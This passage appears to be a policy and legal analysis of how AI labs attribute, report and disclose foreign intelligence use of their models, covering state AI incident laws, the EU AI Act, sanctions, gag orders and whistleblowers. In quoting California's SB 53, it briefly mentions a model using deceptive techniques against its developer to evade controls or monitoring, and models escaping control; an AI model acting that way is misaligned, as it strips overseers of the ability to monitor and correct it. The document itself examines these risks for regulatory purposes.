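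Wrongful bans are another problem. From July to December 2025, users appealed about 52,000 bans, and Anthropic reversed about 1,700 (3 per cent). That rate doesn't measure how many bans were wrong, because many wronged users may not have appealed and Anthropic was judging its own decisions. A lab that treats Chinese-language prompts as suspicious will mostly inconvenience Chinese speakers who have nothing to do with the Chinese state.

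Labs can reduce the conflict by starting with the least intrusive evidence. Khilar's timing method uses no text, and labs already keep payment records for billing. They could require two independent warnings from such evidence before anyone reads a customer's requests, and record who reads them. This would miss an officer who uses one account and draws little attention, but reading everyone's requests would catch few such officers and produce many false alarms.

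A stricter rule makes sense for a model as restricted as Mythos. It seems fair to require all of its customers to accept logging, because they are few, they can use other models for confidential work, and a single concealed user could do great harm. For ordinary models, labs should keep offering zero retention to customers they have checked, but not to resellers who can't say who their users are.

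### From an account to a state

Attribution is a finding, with a stated level of confidence, about who is behind an account or operation. The investigator has to connect the account to a person, the person to an employer, and the employer's work to a state's instructions. People often mistake evidence of one connection for evidence of the next.

Investigators can most easily connect an account to a person when that person makes mistakes. Anthropic used request metadata to identify individual DeepSeek researchers, and one suspected Midnight Blizzard operator used the handle "JackPoterz". A name or passport may belong to someone who was paid to open the account, so investigators also need evidence of who used it.

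An AI company can identify a user without learning who they work for. Anthropic identified two operators of a hacking group in the Chinese city of Changsha as computer-science undergraduates. One had interned at a Chinese security company and was applying for an offensive hacking job at another. The group scanned foreign government networks and collected material that would interest Chinese intelligence, but when the operators broke into systems by hand, their victims were all in China. They may have been working for a state contractor, hoping to impress one, or selling what they found. Anthropic called the operation espionage but did not name an agency behind it.

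State direction is the hardest thing to show. Anthropic had high confidence that two Iranian surveillance units were associated with the country's paramilitary and domestic security agencies, partly because the units responded to tasks from senior officials. It had medium confidence that a contractor ran a Chinese briefing operation for government clients. It had only low confidence that the group recruiting informants in Syria was a contractor and not a state security body. That group looked for people with relatives in Xinjiang, whom it could pressure only with help from China's domestic security agencies, but it also drafted sales brochures for government customers.

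Content that matches a state's views is much weaker evidence that the state is behind it. A man in Bangladesh ran 29 Claude accounts that produced fake news favouring the Awami League, and some of it also suited India's interests. Anthropic found no proof that the party or any government had directed him.

A chain of likely steps can still end in a coin toss. Suppose the lab is 90 per cent sure who used the account. If that is right, it is 80 per cent sure of the employer, and if that is right too, 70 per cent sure that a state ordered the work. The chance that the whole account is correct is

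0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 ≈ 0.5, or 50%.

A report that uses the phrase "high confidence" should specify which step of the attribution the phrase applies to. For example, Anthropic was highly confident that two groups of accounts belonged to the same Chinese briefing operation, but only moderately confident that a contractor ran it.

### Comparing the possible explanations

Evidence helps identify a user only if it is more likely under one explanation than another. Chinese-language prompts sent during Beijing office hours are equally consistent with an intelligence service, a contractor and a private company. Skill was once a sign of state involvement, but Anthropic no longer considers it a reliable one, because AI lets one person do work that used to take a team.

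| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence service | Internal report formats, orders from officials, access to closed state databases | Sales brochures and bids for government work |
| Contractor | Tenders, invoices, several government clients | Requests that only make sense inside one agency |
| Company acting alone | Answers go into its own products; activity follows its release dates | Interest in dissidents or foreign ministries with no commercial use |
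| Criminal | Extortion, resale of data, theft from whoever is easiest to rob | Months of quiet access to officials' mail with no attempt to profit |
| False flag | Obvious clues name one country, while payments and old habits suggest another | Evidence the user couldn't have planted supports the same country |

None of these signs is conclusive on its own. A contractor might also have access to a police database, and an officer might sell stolen data on the side. The investigator should look for evidence that would be expected under one explanation but not the others.

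A Russian-speaking hacker attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, but every attempt to reach it failed. Anthropic classed the hacker as financially motivated because the hacker had earlier robbed hotel-booking and payment companies and tried to get between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for data stolen from one victim. An intelligence service would also want access to the model. A criminal who succeeded could have sold that access to a state, and then the financial and state explanations would both have been partly right.

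False flags are rare in publicly known cases, but some have misled analysts for a time. In 2018 GRU hackers attacked the computers of the Winter Olympics in South Korea with software they had altered to resemble North Korean code, and some early analysts blamed North Korea. A false flag would be easier with an AI model, because an operator could write prompts in Persian, route them through Tehran and mention an Iranian ministry. Investigators should give little weight to anything the user could have typed on purpose, and more to payments, mistakes and habits that go back years.

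Before working through the table, an investigator should also check whether the state user knew the model was Claude. The Chengdu surveillance footage came from a probable military user, but it reached Anthropic because of Moonshot's decision, so it would be wrong to treat it as a Chinese military plan to obtain Claude.

### What the lab can establish, and what takes a government

A lab can usually establish on its own which accounts share a payment method or a program, what their users asked, and which of its rules they broke. This is enough to close the accounts and warn victims. If a user is careless, the lab can sometimes also use public records to identify the user's employer. Anthropic, for example, named Mali's intelligence service without citing any government's help.

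Other companies and governments hold most of the remaining evidence. A bank knows who pays the card bill, and a phone company knows who rents the number. A lab can ask them, but only a government can compel them to answer. Governments can also intercept messages between an operator and a superior, question informants and arrest people, and so might learn who gave the order. If a front company makes no mistakes, such evidence may be the only way to distinguish it from a real business.

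Outside researchers can supply some of the evidence that a company lacks. All Eyes on Wagner, which tracks Russian influence in Africa, tipped off Anthropic about propaganda in the Central African Republic and independently confirmed who was running it. Anthropic linked the main user to Politology, an organisation that analysts believe the SVR took over in late 2023.

When a lab and a government blame the same state, they may not have reached that conclusion independently. If Anthropic tells the FBI that it suspects Russia, and an official later tells reporters that intelligence points to Russia, both statements may be based on the same logs. The Midnight Blizzard finding has a similar weakness, because Anthropic compared its case with attributions that others had already published. A lab can reduce this problem by recording its conclusion and level of confidence before it hears the government's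 view.

Companies also have reasons to name a particular country at a particular time. A RAND political scientist, cited in TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*, suggested that Anthropic may have published its February accusations to strengthen the case against selling chips to China. Such a motive wouldn't make the accusations false, but it is a reason to ask for the evidence behind each step of the attribution.

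Government help in identifying a concealed user is least dependable when the user belongs to that same government. When the FBI looked for the user of NSO's phone-tracking tool, it found that the user was the FBI. A lab that suspects a customer with a false name is an American agency would do better to take its evidence to an inspector general or a congressional committee than to an agency that might be the customer.

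## Deciding what must be reported, and to whom

If a lab discovers that a customer is a front for a foreign intelligence service, American AI law does not require it to tell anyone. If a foreign state obtains a model's weights, the lab has to report the loss under these laws only if someone dies or is injured as a result. Other laws, most of them written without AI in mind, require reporting in some of the remaining cases.

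### The state laws on AI incidents

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act will take effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Illinois's SB 315 will take effect the same day, according to the software distributor Carahsoft. All three laws apply to anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, but only developers with annual revenue above $500 million can be fined. A developer based elsewhere is also covered if people in the state can use its model, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

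Developers must report any "critical safety incident", which the three laws define in almost the same words. The Californian text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), lists four kinds:

1. "Unauthorized access to, modification of, or exfiltration of, the model weights" that "results in death or bodily injury".
2. Actual harm from a "catastrophic risk".
3. Loss of control of a model, if this kills or injures someone.
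4. A model that uses "deceptive techniques against the frontier developer" to get around its controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk".

A catastrophic risk is a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, escaping its developer's or user's control, or committing a cyberattack or serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision".

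Unauthorised access to weights therefore must be reported only if death or injury follows. California's legislators added this condition late, according to *What SB 53, California’s new AI law, does*. Some summaries omit it, including MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI*, which lists unauthorised access to weights as reportable without mentioning injury.

The condition also affects the deadline. Suppose a state copies a model's weights in January and uses them in an attack that kills someone in June. California gives the lab 15 days to report after it discovers the critical safety incident, so the period wouldn't start until the lab learned of the death and connected it to the theft, which it may never do. All three laws also have a 24-hour deadline for imminent danger to life, but it applies only to critical safety incidents, which exclude a theft that has hurt nobody, even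 if the thief is dangerous.

A customer using a false name does not get access to the weights, so the first item does not apply. The second would rarely apply to spying. In the Chinese espionage campaign of September 2025, people chose the targets and approved the main steps, so a lab could argue that there was meaningful human oversight and that the second item would not apply even if the damage had exceeded $1 billion. The outsiders who used Mythos Preview in April 2026 don't seem to have triggered SB 53's reporting requirement either, since there is no public evidence that they accessed the weights or hurt anyone.

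SB 53 has a wider definition for whistleblowers, which also covers access to weights that causes "damage to, or loss of, property". This definition only helps determine which employees the law protects, and does not oblige the lab to report a theft. The law protects a security engineer responsible for preventing such thefts when they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the Act.

The reporting period starts earlier in New York and Illinois than in California. New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives a developer 72 hours from when it knows enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident has occurred. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* uses the same test. All three states exempt the reports from public-records laws and will publish only anonymised annual summaries, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

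### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it directly or indirectly leads to death; serious harm to health, property or the environment; a "serious and irreversible disruption" of critical infrastructure; or a breach of EU laws protecting fundamental rights. This definition is broader than the American one because one death or one serious rights violation can be enough.

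The Act's Code of Practice, which labs can sign to show that they comply, adds deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. Signatories have five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, such as the exfiltration of weights, so they should report a theft of weights within that time. A lab could argue that a theft isn't a serious incident until one of the Act's listed harms, such as a death, follows. But the Code would make little sense if signatories could wait for that harm before reporting the theft. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have signed the Code, and Meta has not.

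### Rules that were not written for AI

Companies with shares listed in the United States must disclose material cybersecurity incidents under Item 1.05 of the Securities and Exchange Commission's Form 8-K. An incident is material if a reasonable investor would probably consider it important. The company must decide this without unreasonable delay and, if the incident is material, file within four business days of that decision, unless the Attorney General allows more time. The filing is public, but it does not have to name a suspected state.

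A lab with no listed shares has no such duty. Alphabet, Google's parent company, has one but is so large that it might judge the theft of one model immaterial. The same theft would almost certainly be material to a listed company that sold little else.

A lab could easily overlook its reporting duty under sanctions law. A US lab that finds a sanctioned service such as the GRU behind an account must freeze any property in which the service has an interest, such as prepaid credit, and report this to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC) within ten business days. The same deadline applies when a company rejects a transaction because sanctions forbid it.

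Export law does not generally require a company to report its own violations. A lab that thinks it has broken the rules can send a voluntary self-disclosure to BIS, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, and normally has 180 days from its first notice to submit a full report. Disclosure can greatly reduce the penalty, while BIS's guidelines treat deliberately hiding a significant violation as an aggravating factor. A lab that was deceived by a user may have no violation to disclose, unless it learned the truth and left the user's account open.

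The federal rule that could matter most is unfinished. It would implement the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA), which Congress passed in 2022. Only once the rule takes effect will companies in critical sectors have to report substantial incidents to CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24 hours (Nextgov, *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September*, 2026). CISA sent the final version to the White House on 1 October 2026 (Paubox, *The CIRCIA final rule is at the White House*, 2026), and it was still awaiting review on 10 November (Mascellino, *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*, 2026).

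The final rule may not cover AI labs. The 2024 proposal covered most larger companies in 16 sectors, including information technology, so it would probably have applied to the big labs. But CISA held further meetings on the proposal in June 2026, and *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead* (Fein, Skeath and Leslie, 2026) predicted that it would change.

| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | Report public? | Penalty |
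|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Critical safety incident | 15 days from discovery; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office of Emergency Services; for 24-hour reports, a suitable authority such as the police | No | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same | 72 hours from reasonable belief; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Office in the Department of Financial Services; 24-hour reports as in California | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
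| Illinois SB 315 (from 2027) | Same | Same as New York | Emergency management agency and Attorney General; 24-hour reports as in California | No | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Without undue delay; 2 to 15 days under the Code | AI Office, sometimes national authorities | Not routinely | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Material cybersecurity incident at a listed company | Four business days after finding it material | Securities and Exchange Commission | Yes | SEC enforcement |
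| Sanctions reports | Frozen property or rejected transaction | Ten business days | OFAC | Not routinely | Civil penalties |
| Export self-disclosure | Possible violation | Voluntary | BIS | Not routinely | None for silence alone, but it can raise the penalty for the violation |
| CIRCIA (not yet in effect) | Substantial incident at a covered company | 72 hours; 24 hours for ransom payments | CISA | No | Subpoena, then court action |

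A company may have other reporting duties if an intruder takes something besides the model. If personal data leaks, EU privacy law generally gives a company 72 hours to notify the regulator, and every US state has its own breach law. Many Pentagon contractors also have 72 hours to report an intrusion into systems that hold certain defence information.

### Four invented cases

**Front company.** A Dubai trading firm secretly run by the GRU buys ordinary API access from an American lab. It uses the model for a year to translate stolen documents and draft phishing emails.

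**Stolen credentials.** A foreign intelligence service steals a login from a bank included in a lab's limited release of a restricted model. The service uses the model for two weeks but does not otherwise compromise the lab's servers.

**Copied weights.** State hackers copy the weights of the lab's best model. Nobody has been hurt, as far as the lab knows.

**Home service.** A US agency has agreed to use a model to find flaws in its own networks, and it also uses the model to break into foreign networks.

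| Rule | Front company | Stolen credentials | Copied weights | Home service |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois | No | No | Only if death or injury follows | No |
| EU AI Act and Code | Only if a listed harm follows, such as a serious rights violation | Arguable as a serious cybersecurity breach | Yes for a signatory, on the better reading | Unlikely |
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | Unlikely | If material to the lab; the bank must decide for itself | Probably, if the lab is listed | Unlikely |
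| Sanctions reports | Yes, if the lab holds the GRU's credit or rejects its payment | Usually no, because the bank pays the bill | No | No |
| Export self-disclosure | Voluntary, if the lab knowingly continued the service | Usually nothing to disclose | Usually nothing to disclose, because the lab exported nothing | No |
| CIRCIA, under the 2024 proposal | Unlikely | Possibly, for the bank and the lab | Probably, if it covers the lab | No |

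With one exception, the front company and the home service trigger the fewest duties, because in both cases the lab itself opened the account. The exception is the sanctions report on the GRU. If the front company belonged to a service that isn't on the sanctions list, the lab might have no firm deadline at all.

A lab has the fewest reporting duties when the intelligence service is its own country's. The state laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from catastrophic risk, and an agency that breaks its agreement with a lab has not necessarily broken the law. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. If the agency acts illegally, US rules on intelligence oversight require the agency, not the lab, to report it to the president's Intelligence Oversight Board.

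The gap in the state laws is clearest in the case of stolen credentials. A hostile intelligence service has used a model that the lab considered too dangerous to sell openly, but none of the three states would require the lab to report it.

### Voluntary channels

A lab with no duty to report can still report voluntarily. The FBI investigates both espionage and hacking in the United States, so it is the natural first contact about a foreign intelligence service. The lab should preserve its logs before closing the suspected user's account, because the FBI may want them. The FBI may also want the account left open so that it can watch the user.

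CISA is more useful when other companies might be victims. Mascellino reported that CISA's voluntary reporting form now asks for details from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques. These details make reports from different companies easier to compare.

The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests the models, so it could help judge what a thief can do with a stolen copy. But it can't compel a bank or phone company to identify a customer, so a company that reports to CAISI should also report to the FBI.

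Other labs may be able to act faster than a government, since a spy banned from one model will probably try another. OpenAI's warning to Anthropic about a banned user exposed a propaganda network in Kenya. A cloud provider may know the name behind an account that the lab knows only by number. The lab should also tell affected customers quickly. In the stolen-credentials case, only the bank can find out how the intelligence service got the login and what else it took.

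### What a lab may hand over about a customer

The Stored Communications Act of 1986 limits what some online services can voluntarily disclose about their customers. It covers services that let the public send messages and "remote computing services" that store or process the public's data. AI services fit the second category fairly well because their models process what customers send. However, the Act protects the contents held by a remote computing service only if the provider may not access them for purposes other than storing or processing them. If a lab's terms let it train on conversations or study them for safety research, the Act may not protect those conversations. The courts don't appear to have settled whether the Act covers AI services, so a cautious lab would assume that it does.

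If it does, the lab may give records, such as names, payment details and network addresses, to another private company without a legal demand, but not contents, such as prompts and answers. It may not voluntarily give either to an American government agency unless an exception applies.

A lab may disclose a customer's material if the customer consents. This helps in the stolen-credentials case because the bank will presumably want an investigation. A lab may also disclose what is necessary to protect its own rights or property. This should cover a customer who used fraud to distill the model, but it is a weaker basis for handing over the files of a paying customer who only translated documents. Finally, the lab may disclose relevant material if it believes in good faith that an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury requires disclosure without delay.

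Another exception lets a provider disclose contents to police if it obtained them "inadvertently" and they seem to concern a crime. This probably doesn't help a lab much, because contents found by a filter built to look for crimes weren't obtained inadvertently.

The Act mostly doesn't restrict what a lab can reveal about the theft of its own weights, because the evidence comes from the lab's servers and not from a customer's messages. Its definition of a government also covers only American ones, so on its face the Act lets a lab give a customer's records to a foreign government more freely than to the FBI.

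The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 avoids some of these limits by letting companies share technical signs of an attack with each other and the government, even where other laws would forbid it. It also protects them from lawsuits over that sharing. In both cases, companies must first remove irrelevant personal details. But Congress gave the law an expiration date, and Geller (2026), in *AI threats create ‘urgent’ need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, reported that trade associations were asking in November for a ten-year extension. A lab should check that the law is in force before relying on it. Even when in force, the law covers hacking but not a spy's use of a model for translation.

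### Whether labs should have a wider duty

New York's legislature has already passed a reporting requirement. The first version of the RAISE Act, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), covered "theft, misappropriation, malicious use, inadvertent release, unauthorized access, or escape" of a model's weights, and also "unauthorized use of a frontier model". Nobody had to be hurt, but the incident had to provide "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

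Governor Kathy Hochul signed this version in December 2025 but complained that it would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity", as Davis Wright Tremaine reported. Amendments signed the following March replaced it with California's definition before it took effect. The old text would very likely have covered the copied weights, and probably the stolen credentials if the model was as good at hacking as Mythos. It is less clear whether it would have covered a GRU officer using the model to translate documents, because that may not increase the risk of a billion-dollar disaster.

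The case for restoring something like it is that each lab sees only its own part of an operation. A government that received reports from several labs might recognise one service behind accounts that looked unrelated. Labs also have commercial reasons to keep quiet about a theft, especially when their security was poor, so under a purely voluntary system they will tend not to report the incidents that reflect worst on them.

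Critics of wide reporting duties worry first about false alarms. Companies raised the same objection to CIRCIA, warning that under CISA's definition the agency would receive too many low-impact reports and collect sensitive information from victims, according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements* (2026). In the earlier example of a lab with a million accounts, a duty to report every account flagged by the first test would give the authorities the names of about 1,000 innocent customers. Even after a second test, innocent customers could outnumber the spies, so no automatic test should trigger a duty to name a customer.

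Reporting stolen weights raises less of this problem, because the report need not name any customer. Labs would also have far fewer thefts to report.

A second worry is that reports will reveal how labs catch spies. The state laws mostly avoid this by requiring little beyond the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. But a hostile service that obtained even a short report would learn which of its accounts to abandon, and the agencies holding the reports are targets themselves. In 2024 hackers broke into a CISA system used for the security plans of chemical plants.

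Reports can also go unused, as the one about Matrix Churchill did at British Customs. CISA still had hundreds of critical vacancies in September 2026 (Geller, 2026, *CISA is on the verge of filling hundreds of critical vacancies*). State emergency-management offices have no particular expertise in foreign espionage. California's office can pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to.

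A wider duty could also discourage labs from looking, because a lab that must report whatever it discovers can comply most easily by discovering less. Legislators would have to combine the duty with minimum standards for logging and monitoring, which would make the law more expensive and more intrusive for ordinary customers.

These objections are good reasons to reject a duty to report every suspicious account, but they are much weaker against a duty to report stolen weights. A sensible law would drop the injury condition for weights and require labs to report within 72 hours of reasonably believing that someone had taken them. It could also cover confirmed use of a limited-release model by an unapproved state user, since such a model has few customers and the lab can check them by hand. Labs should report to a federal body with investigators, which should have to acknowledge each report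 and say who is handling it.

A lab could bind itself to report any theft of its model weights without a new law. California's SB 53 already requires large developers to publish a safety framework and lets the state fine them for breaking it, so a promise to report theft would be enforceable if the lab included it in its framework.

A duty covering government customers would need a different recipient, such as an inspector general, since the federal body might itself be the user.

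## Deciding what the law forbids a lab to say

The Commerce Department sent its June 2026 order to Anthropic in a confidential letter, and Anthropic announced the order the same day. If the FBI had instead demanded a suspected spy's billing records, Anthropic might have had to keep the demand secret for years.

What a lab may legally say about an intelligence service's activity depends largely on how the lab learned of it. A government demand for a customer's data often comes with a gag order, which bans the lab from revealing the demand or its contents. A lab that works under a classified contract has to keep the agency's secrets. A lab that identifies a spy from its own logs is usually free to say so, though it may have other reasons not to.

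### Gag orders

The FBI can use a national security letter (NSL) to demand a customer's name, address, length of service and billing records, but not what the customer typed. The Congressional Research Service's *National Security Letters in Foreign Intelligence Investigations* compares NSLs to administrative subpoenas, which agencies issue without a judge's approval. The FBI can send one when investigating terrorism or "clandestine intelligence activities", so an NSL is an obvious way to trace a foreign service's account.

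The FBI also imposes the gag itself. Before it does, *Counterintelligence Access to Telephone Toll and Transactional Records* (18 U.S.C. § 2709) requires a senior official to certify that disclosure may endanger national security or someone's safety, or interfere with an investigation or diplomatic relations. The lab may then tell only its lawyers, the people it needs in order to comply, and anyone the FBI approves, all of whom must also keep the secret.

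Under the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), the government can obtain the conversations themselves. It generally needs an order from a secret court to watch a suspect inside the United States. Section 702 let the government target foreigners abroad without a separate order for each. Instead, the Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence sent companies directives under yearly certifications that the court approved. Both orders and directives require a company to protect the secrecy of the surveillance.

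Section 702 expired in June 2026, according to *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying* (Baratta, 2026). A transitional rule keeps existing directives in force until they expire, so a lab may still be under one. The lapse did not affect NSLs or individual court orders. *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress* (Sledge, 2026) reported in November that Representative Jim Himes and Senator Mark Warner were pushing to renew Section 702 before the new Congress met.

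Police and prosecutors more often use ordinary warrants and subpoenas. Under 18 U.S.C. § 2705(b), they can ask a judge to forbid the provider to tell anyone about the request. The judge must agree if there is reason to believe that disclosure will endanger someone, help a suspect flee, lead to tampering with evidence or witnesses, or otherwise seriously jeopardise an investigation.

| Demand | How long the gag lasts | How a lab can challenge it |
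|---|---|---|
| National security letter | No end date in the statute; the FBI reviews it when the case closes or after three years | Notify the government or petition a court |
| FISA order or directive | No fixed end | Petition the secret court |
| Warrant, subpoena or court order with a § 2705(b) gag | As long as the judge thinks appropriate; Justice Department policy since 2017 is usually a year at most | Ask the court that issued it |

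A lab can contest an NSL gag without filing a lawsuit. Once it notifies the government that it objects, the government has 30 days to ask a court to uphold the gag, according to the legal publisher FindLaw. Courts have rarely lifted these gags. According to EPIC's *National Security Letters*, the first recipient to have one lifted was an internet provider. Its owner, Nicholas Merrill, received the letter in 2004 and won in 2015. Anyone who knowingly breaks an NSL gag to obstruct an investigation faces up to five years in prison.

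A company can also fight a FISA directive without the public hearing about it. Yahoo challenged one under a forerunner of Section 702 and lost on appeal in 2008. The court published its opinion with the company's name blacked out, and the public learned only in 2013 that it was Yahoo. Challenging a § 2705(b) gag can be expensive. In 2023 Twitter withheld data sought under a warrant for Donald Trump's account while it challenged the warrant's 180-day gag. An appeals court upheld both the gag and a $350,000 fine for the delay.

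An NSL gag forbids a lab to disclose the demand, but it doesn't cover everything the lab knows about the customer. If a lab discovers a front company in March and receives an NSL about it in April, then under the statute's wording it could still publish what it found in March, as long as it didn't reveal the FBI's interest. But few lawyers would advise it to publish without asking the FBI first, because the report might warn the suspect and look like obstruction.

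These laws compel a lab to hand over data about its users, not to let an agency use its model. So a gag order can explain why a lab won't discuss a suspected spy among its customers, but it is a poor explanation for a lab's silence about the NSA's own use of Mythos.

### What transparency reports can show

A company under a gag may publish rough totals of the national security demands it has received. The U.S. Code's *Public Reporting by Persons Subject to Orders* (50 U.S.C. § 1874) allows four formats. A company can report twice a year in bands of 1,000 or 500, with separate figures for different kinds of demand. It can instead publish one combined total, either twice a year in bands of 250 or once a year in bands of 100 after a year's delay.

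The lowest band in every reporting format starts at zero. A lab that reports "0–99" may have received anywhere from no demands to 99, and a change within that range would not show. A company that has received no demands is under no gag and can say it has received none, but many companies use the bands anyway.

Twitter tried to publish the exact numbers of national security requests it received in 2013, and sued when the FBI refused to allow it. In *Twitter v. Garland* (2023), the federal appeals court for the western states applied the strictest test for limits on speech and still ruled for the government. After reading classified evidence, the judges accepted that exact figures could show foreign adversaries which services the government was watching and which were safer to use. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2024. The ruling binds federal trial courts in California,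 where OpenAI and Anthropic have their headquarters.

OpenAI's *Report on Government Requests for User Data* gives 0–249 national security demands, affecting 0–249 accounts, for July to December 2025. Anthropic's *Government Requests Report* gives 0–99 demands and 0–99 accounts for all of 2024, the same bands as for 2023. None of these figures covers the period since Mythos Preview came out.

The labs may publish exact figures for ordinary demands, which are more informative.

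| Lab and period | Account records | Prompts and answers | Emergency requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July to December 2024 | 57 | 13 | 1 |
| OpenAI, July to December 2025 | 224 | 75 | 10 |
| OpenAI, January to June 2026 | 620 | 146 | 28 |
| Anthropic, January to June 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Anthropic, July to December 2025 | 20 | 2 | 0 |

OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page shows that requests to the company for account records rose about elevenfold between the second half of 2024 and the first half of 2026. The page does not break the requests down by type of investigation, and much of the growth probably comes from ordinary crime. Anthropic received its first few requests after a half-year in which it reported none. It updated its *Transparency Hub* on 23 July 2026 with figures on banned accounts up to June, but its newest report on data requests still ended in December 2025.

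Anthropic tells users when a government asks for their data, unless the law forbids it or there is an emergency. So a front company that has received no notice can't conclude that nobody is investigating it.

Congress gets better information than the public does. Every six months, the FBI must inform the House and Senate intelligence and judiciary committees about all its § 2709 requests. The Director of National Intelligence must also publish a yearly national total of national security letters, but without the recipients' names. A legislator's staff should therefore ask the committees, not the lab, whether the lab has received such letters.

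### Classified contracts

Employees who work on classified contracts need security clearances and sign an agreement that binds them for life. Leaking national defence secrets is a crime. A separate statute, 18 U.S.C. § 798, punishes anyone who reveals classified information about communications intelligence, the NSA's main business, with up to ten years in prison.

A lab with a classified contract may not reveal which targets the agency uses the model against, what the agency found or, in most cases, how well the model performed. The agency decides what is secret and sets it out in a classification guide attached to the contract. A lab can't override the guide, even if it thinks the public ought to know.

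However, the existence of a contract is often public. The federal rules for cleared contractors, 32 C.F.R. part 117, let a company announce that it has won a classified contract, along with the general subject and usually the value, unless those facts are classified. Anthropic openly told a court in its *Complaint* (2026) that Claude was on the Pentagon's classified systems. But an agency can classify even the existence of its most sensitive programmes, and a contractor is not allowed to confirm that such a programme exists.

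A lab's board may know less about its classified work than a junior engineer does. The company's senior manager and its security officer must have clearances, but the company can formally exclude other directors from classified information. Even a director with a clearance needs a work-related reason to see a particular secret. The same applies to safety staff, who could write the rules for a model without learning how an agency uses it. A safety chief may therefore honestly deny that the lab is helping with a surveillance programme that its own engineers are working on.

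The law allows a board to be better informed than this. Directors can ask whether the lab has classified contracts, which agencies it serves and what uses the terms forbid, if those facts aren't classified. They can also refuse classified work unless at least one director and one senior safety employee get access to it. The government doesn't have to agree, but a lab whose model the NSA wants has some bargaining power.

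### Whistleblowers

California's SB 53 protects safety staff only when they report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a suitable person inside the company, so it doesn't protect those who go to a journalist. A state law also can't authorise anyone to reveal federal secrets, so an engineer with classified evidence has to use federal channels.

The main federal law protecting whistleblowers at defence contractors, 10 U.S.C. § 4701, covers reports of illegality or gross waste to inspectors general, members of Congress and others. But it excludes disclosures about the activities of intelligence agencies, which fall under a separate and weaker system. Under 50 U.S.C. § 3234, an intelligence contractor's employee may go to an inspector general or the congressional intelligence committees, and the agency may not retaliate. An employee who suffers retaliation must seek an administrative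 review and can't simply sue.

A company's confidentiality agreement is a weaker barrier than classification. Federal law gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer in order to report a suspected crime. An engineer who finds that a lab has hidden a theft of model weights could therefore take the evidence to the FBI despite a strict employment contract.

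No American whistleblower law protects giving classified documents to the press. Reality Winner, who worked for an NSA contractor, was sentenced in 2018 to more than five years in prison for sending a news site a single report on Russian hacking. She could not defend herself by arguing that the report had benefited the public, though many people thought it had.

Oversight bodies are therefore an important audience for what a lab's staff know, provided those bodies can understand it. *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a programme, announced in August 2026, to help such bodies develop the expertise to oversee AI in national security. The programme might help an inspector general ask better questions. But OpenAI also sells to the agencies those bodies oversee, so the bodies should not depend on OpenAI for their training.

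### When the lab finds out by itself

No general American law forbids a lab from announcing that it has found a foreign intelligence service among its users. Classification covers information that the government owns, produces or controls, which normally excludes a lab's own logs. Anthropic's published reports are good evidence of this, since they name Mali's intelligence service and describe a Chinese state security bureau's work in detail, and the US government does not appear to have objected.

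There are narrow exceptions. If a classified FBI tip led the lab to the account, the lab has to keep the tip secret. US law also treats nuclear weapon designs as secret no matter who produces them, so a lab could report that a spy had asked about warheads but might not be able to publish the model's answers.

Often the main obstacle to disclosure is a request from investigators to stay quiet while they watch the account. The FBI may also ask the lab to preserve records for 90 days. Anthropic, which counts these preservation requests separately in its reports, received seven in the second half of 2025, covering 29 accounts. Neither kind of request is a gag order. A lab will usually have good reason to cooperate, but it should ask for a date to review its silence, because an informal request can keep it quiet for longer than a court order would.

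Privacy law may stop the lab from publishing a customer's prompts, and European data protection law may limit what it says about a named person, but neither prevents it from describing the operation in general terms. The lab may also have promised confidentiality by contract to a customer, such as a bank whose login a spy stole. A front company that lied about its identity would have a much weaker claim to confidentiality.

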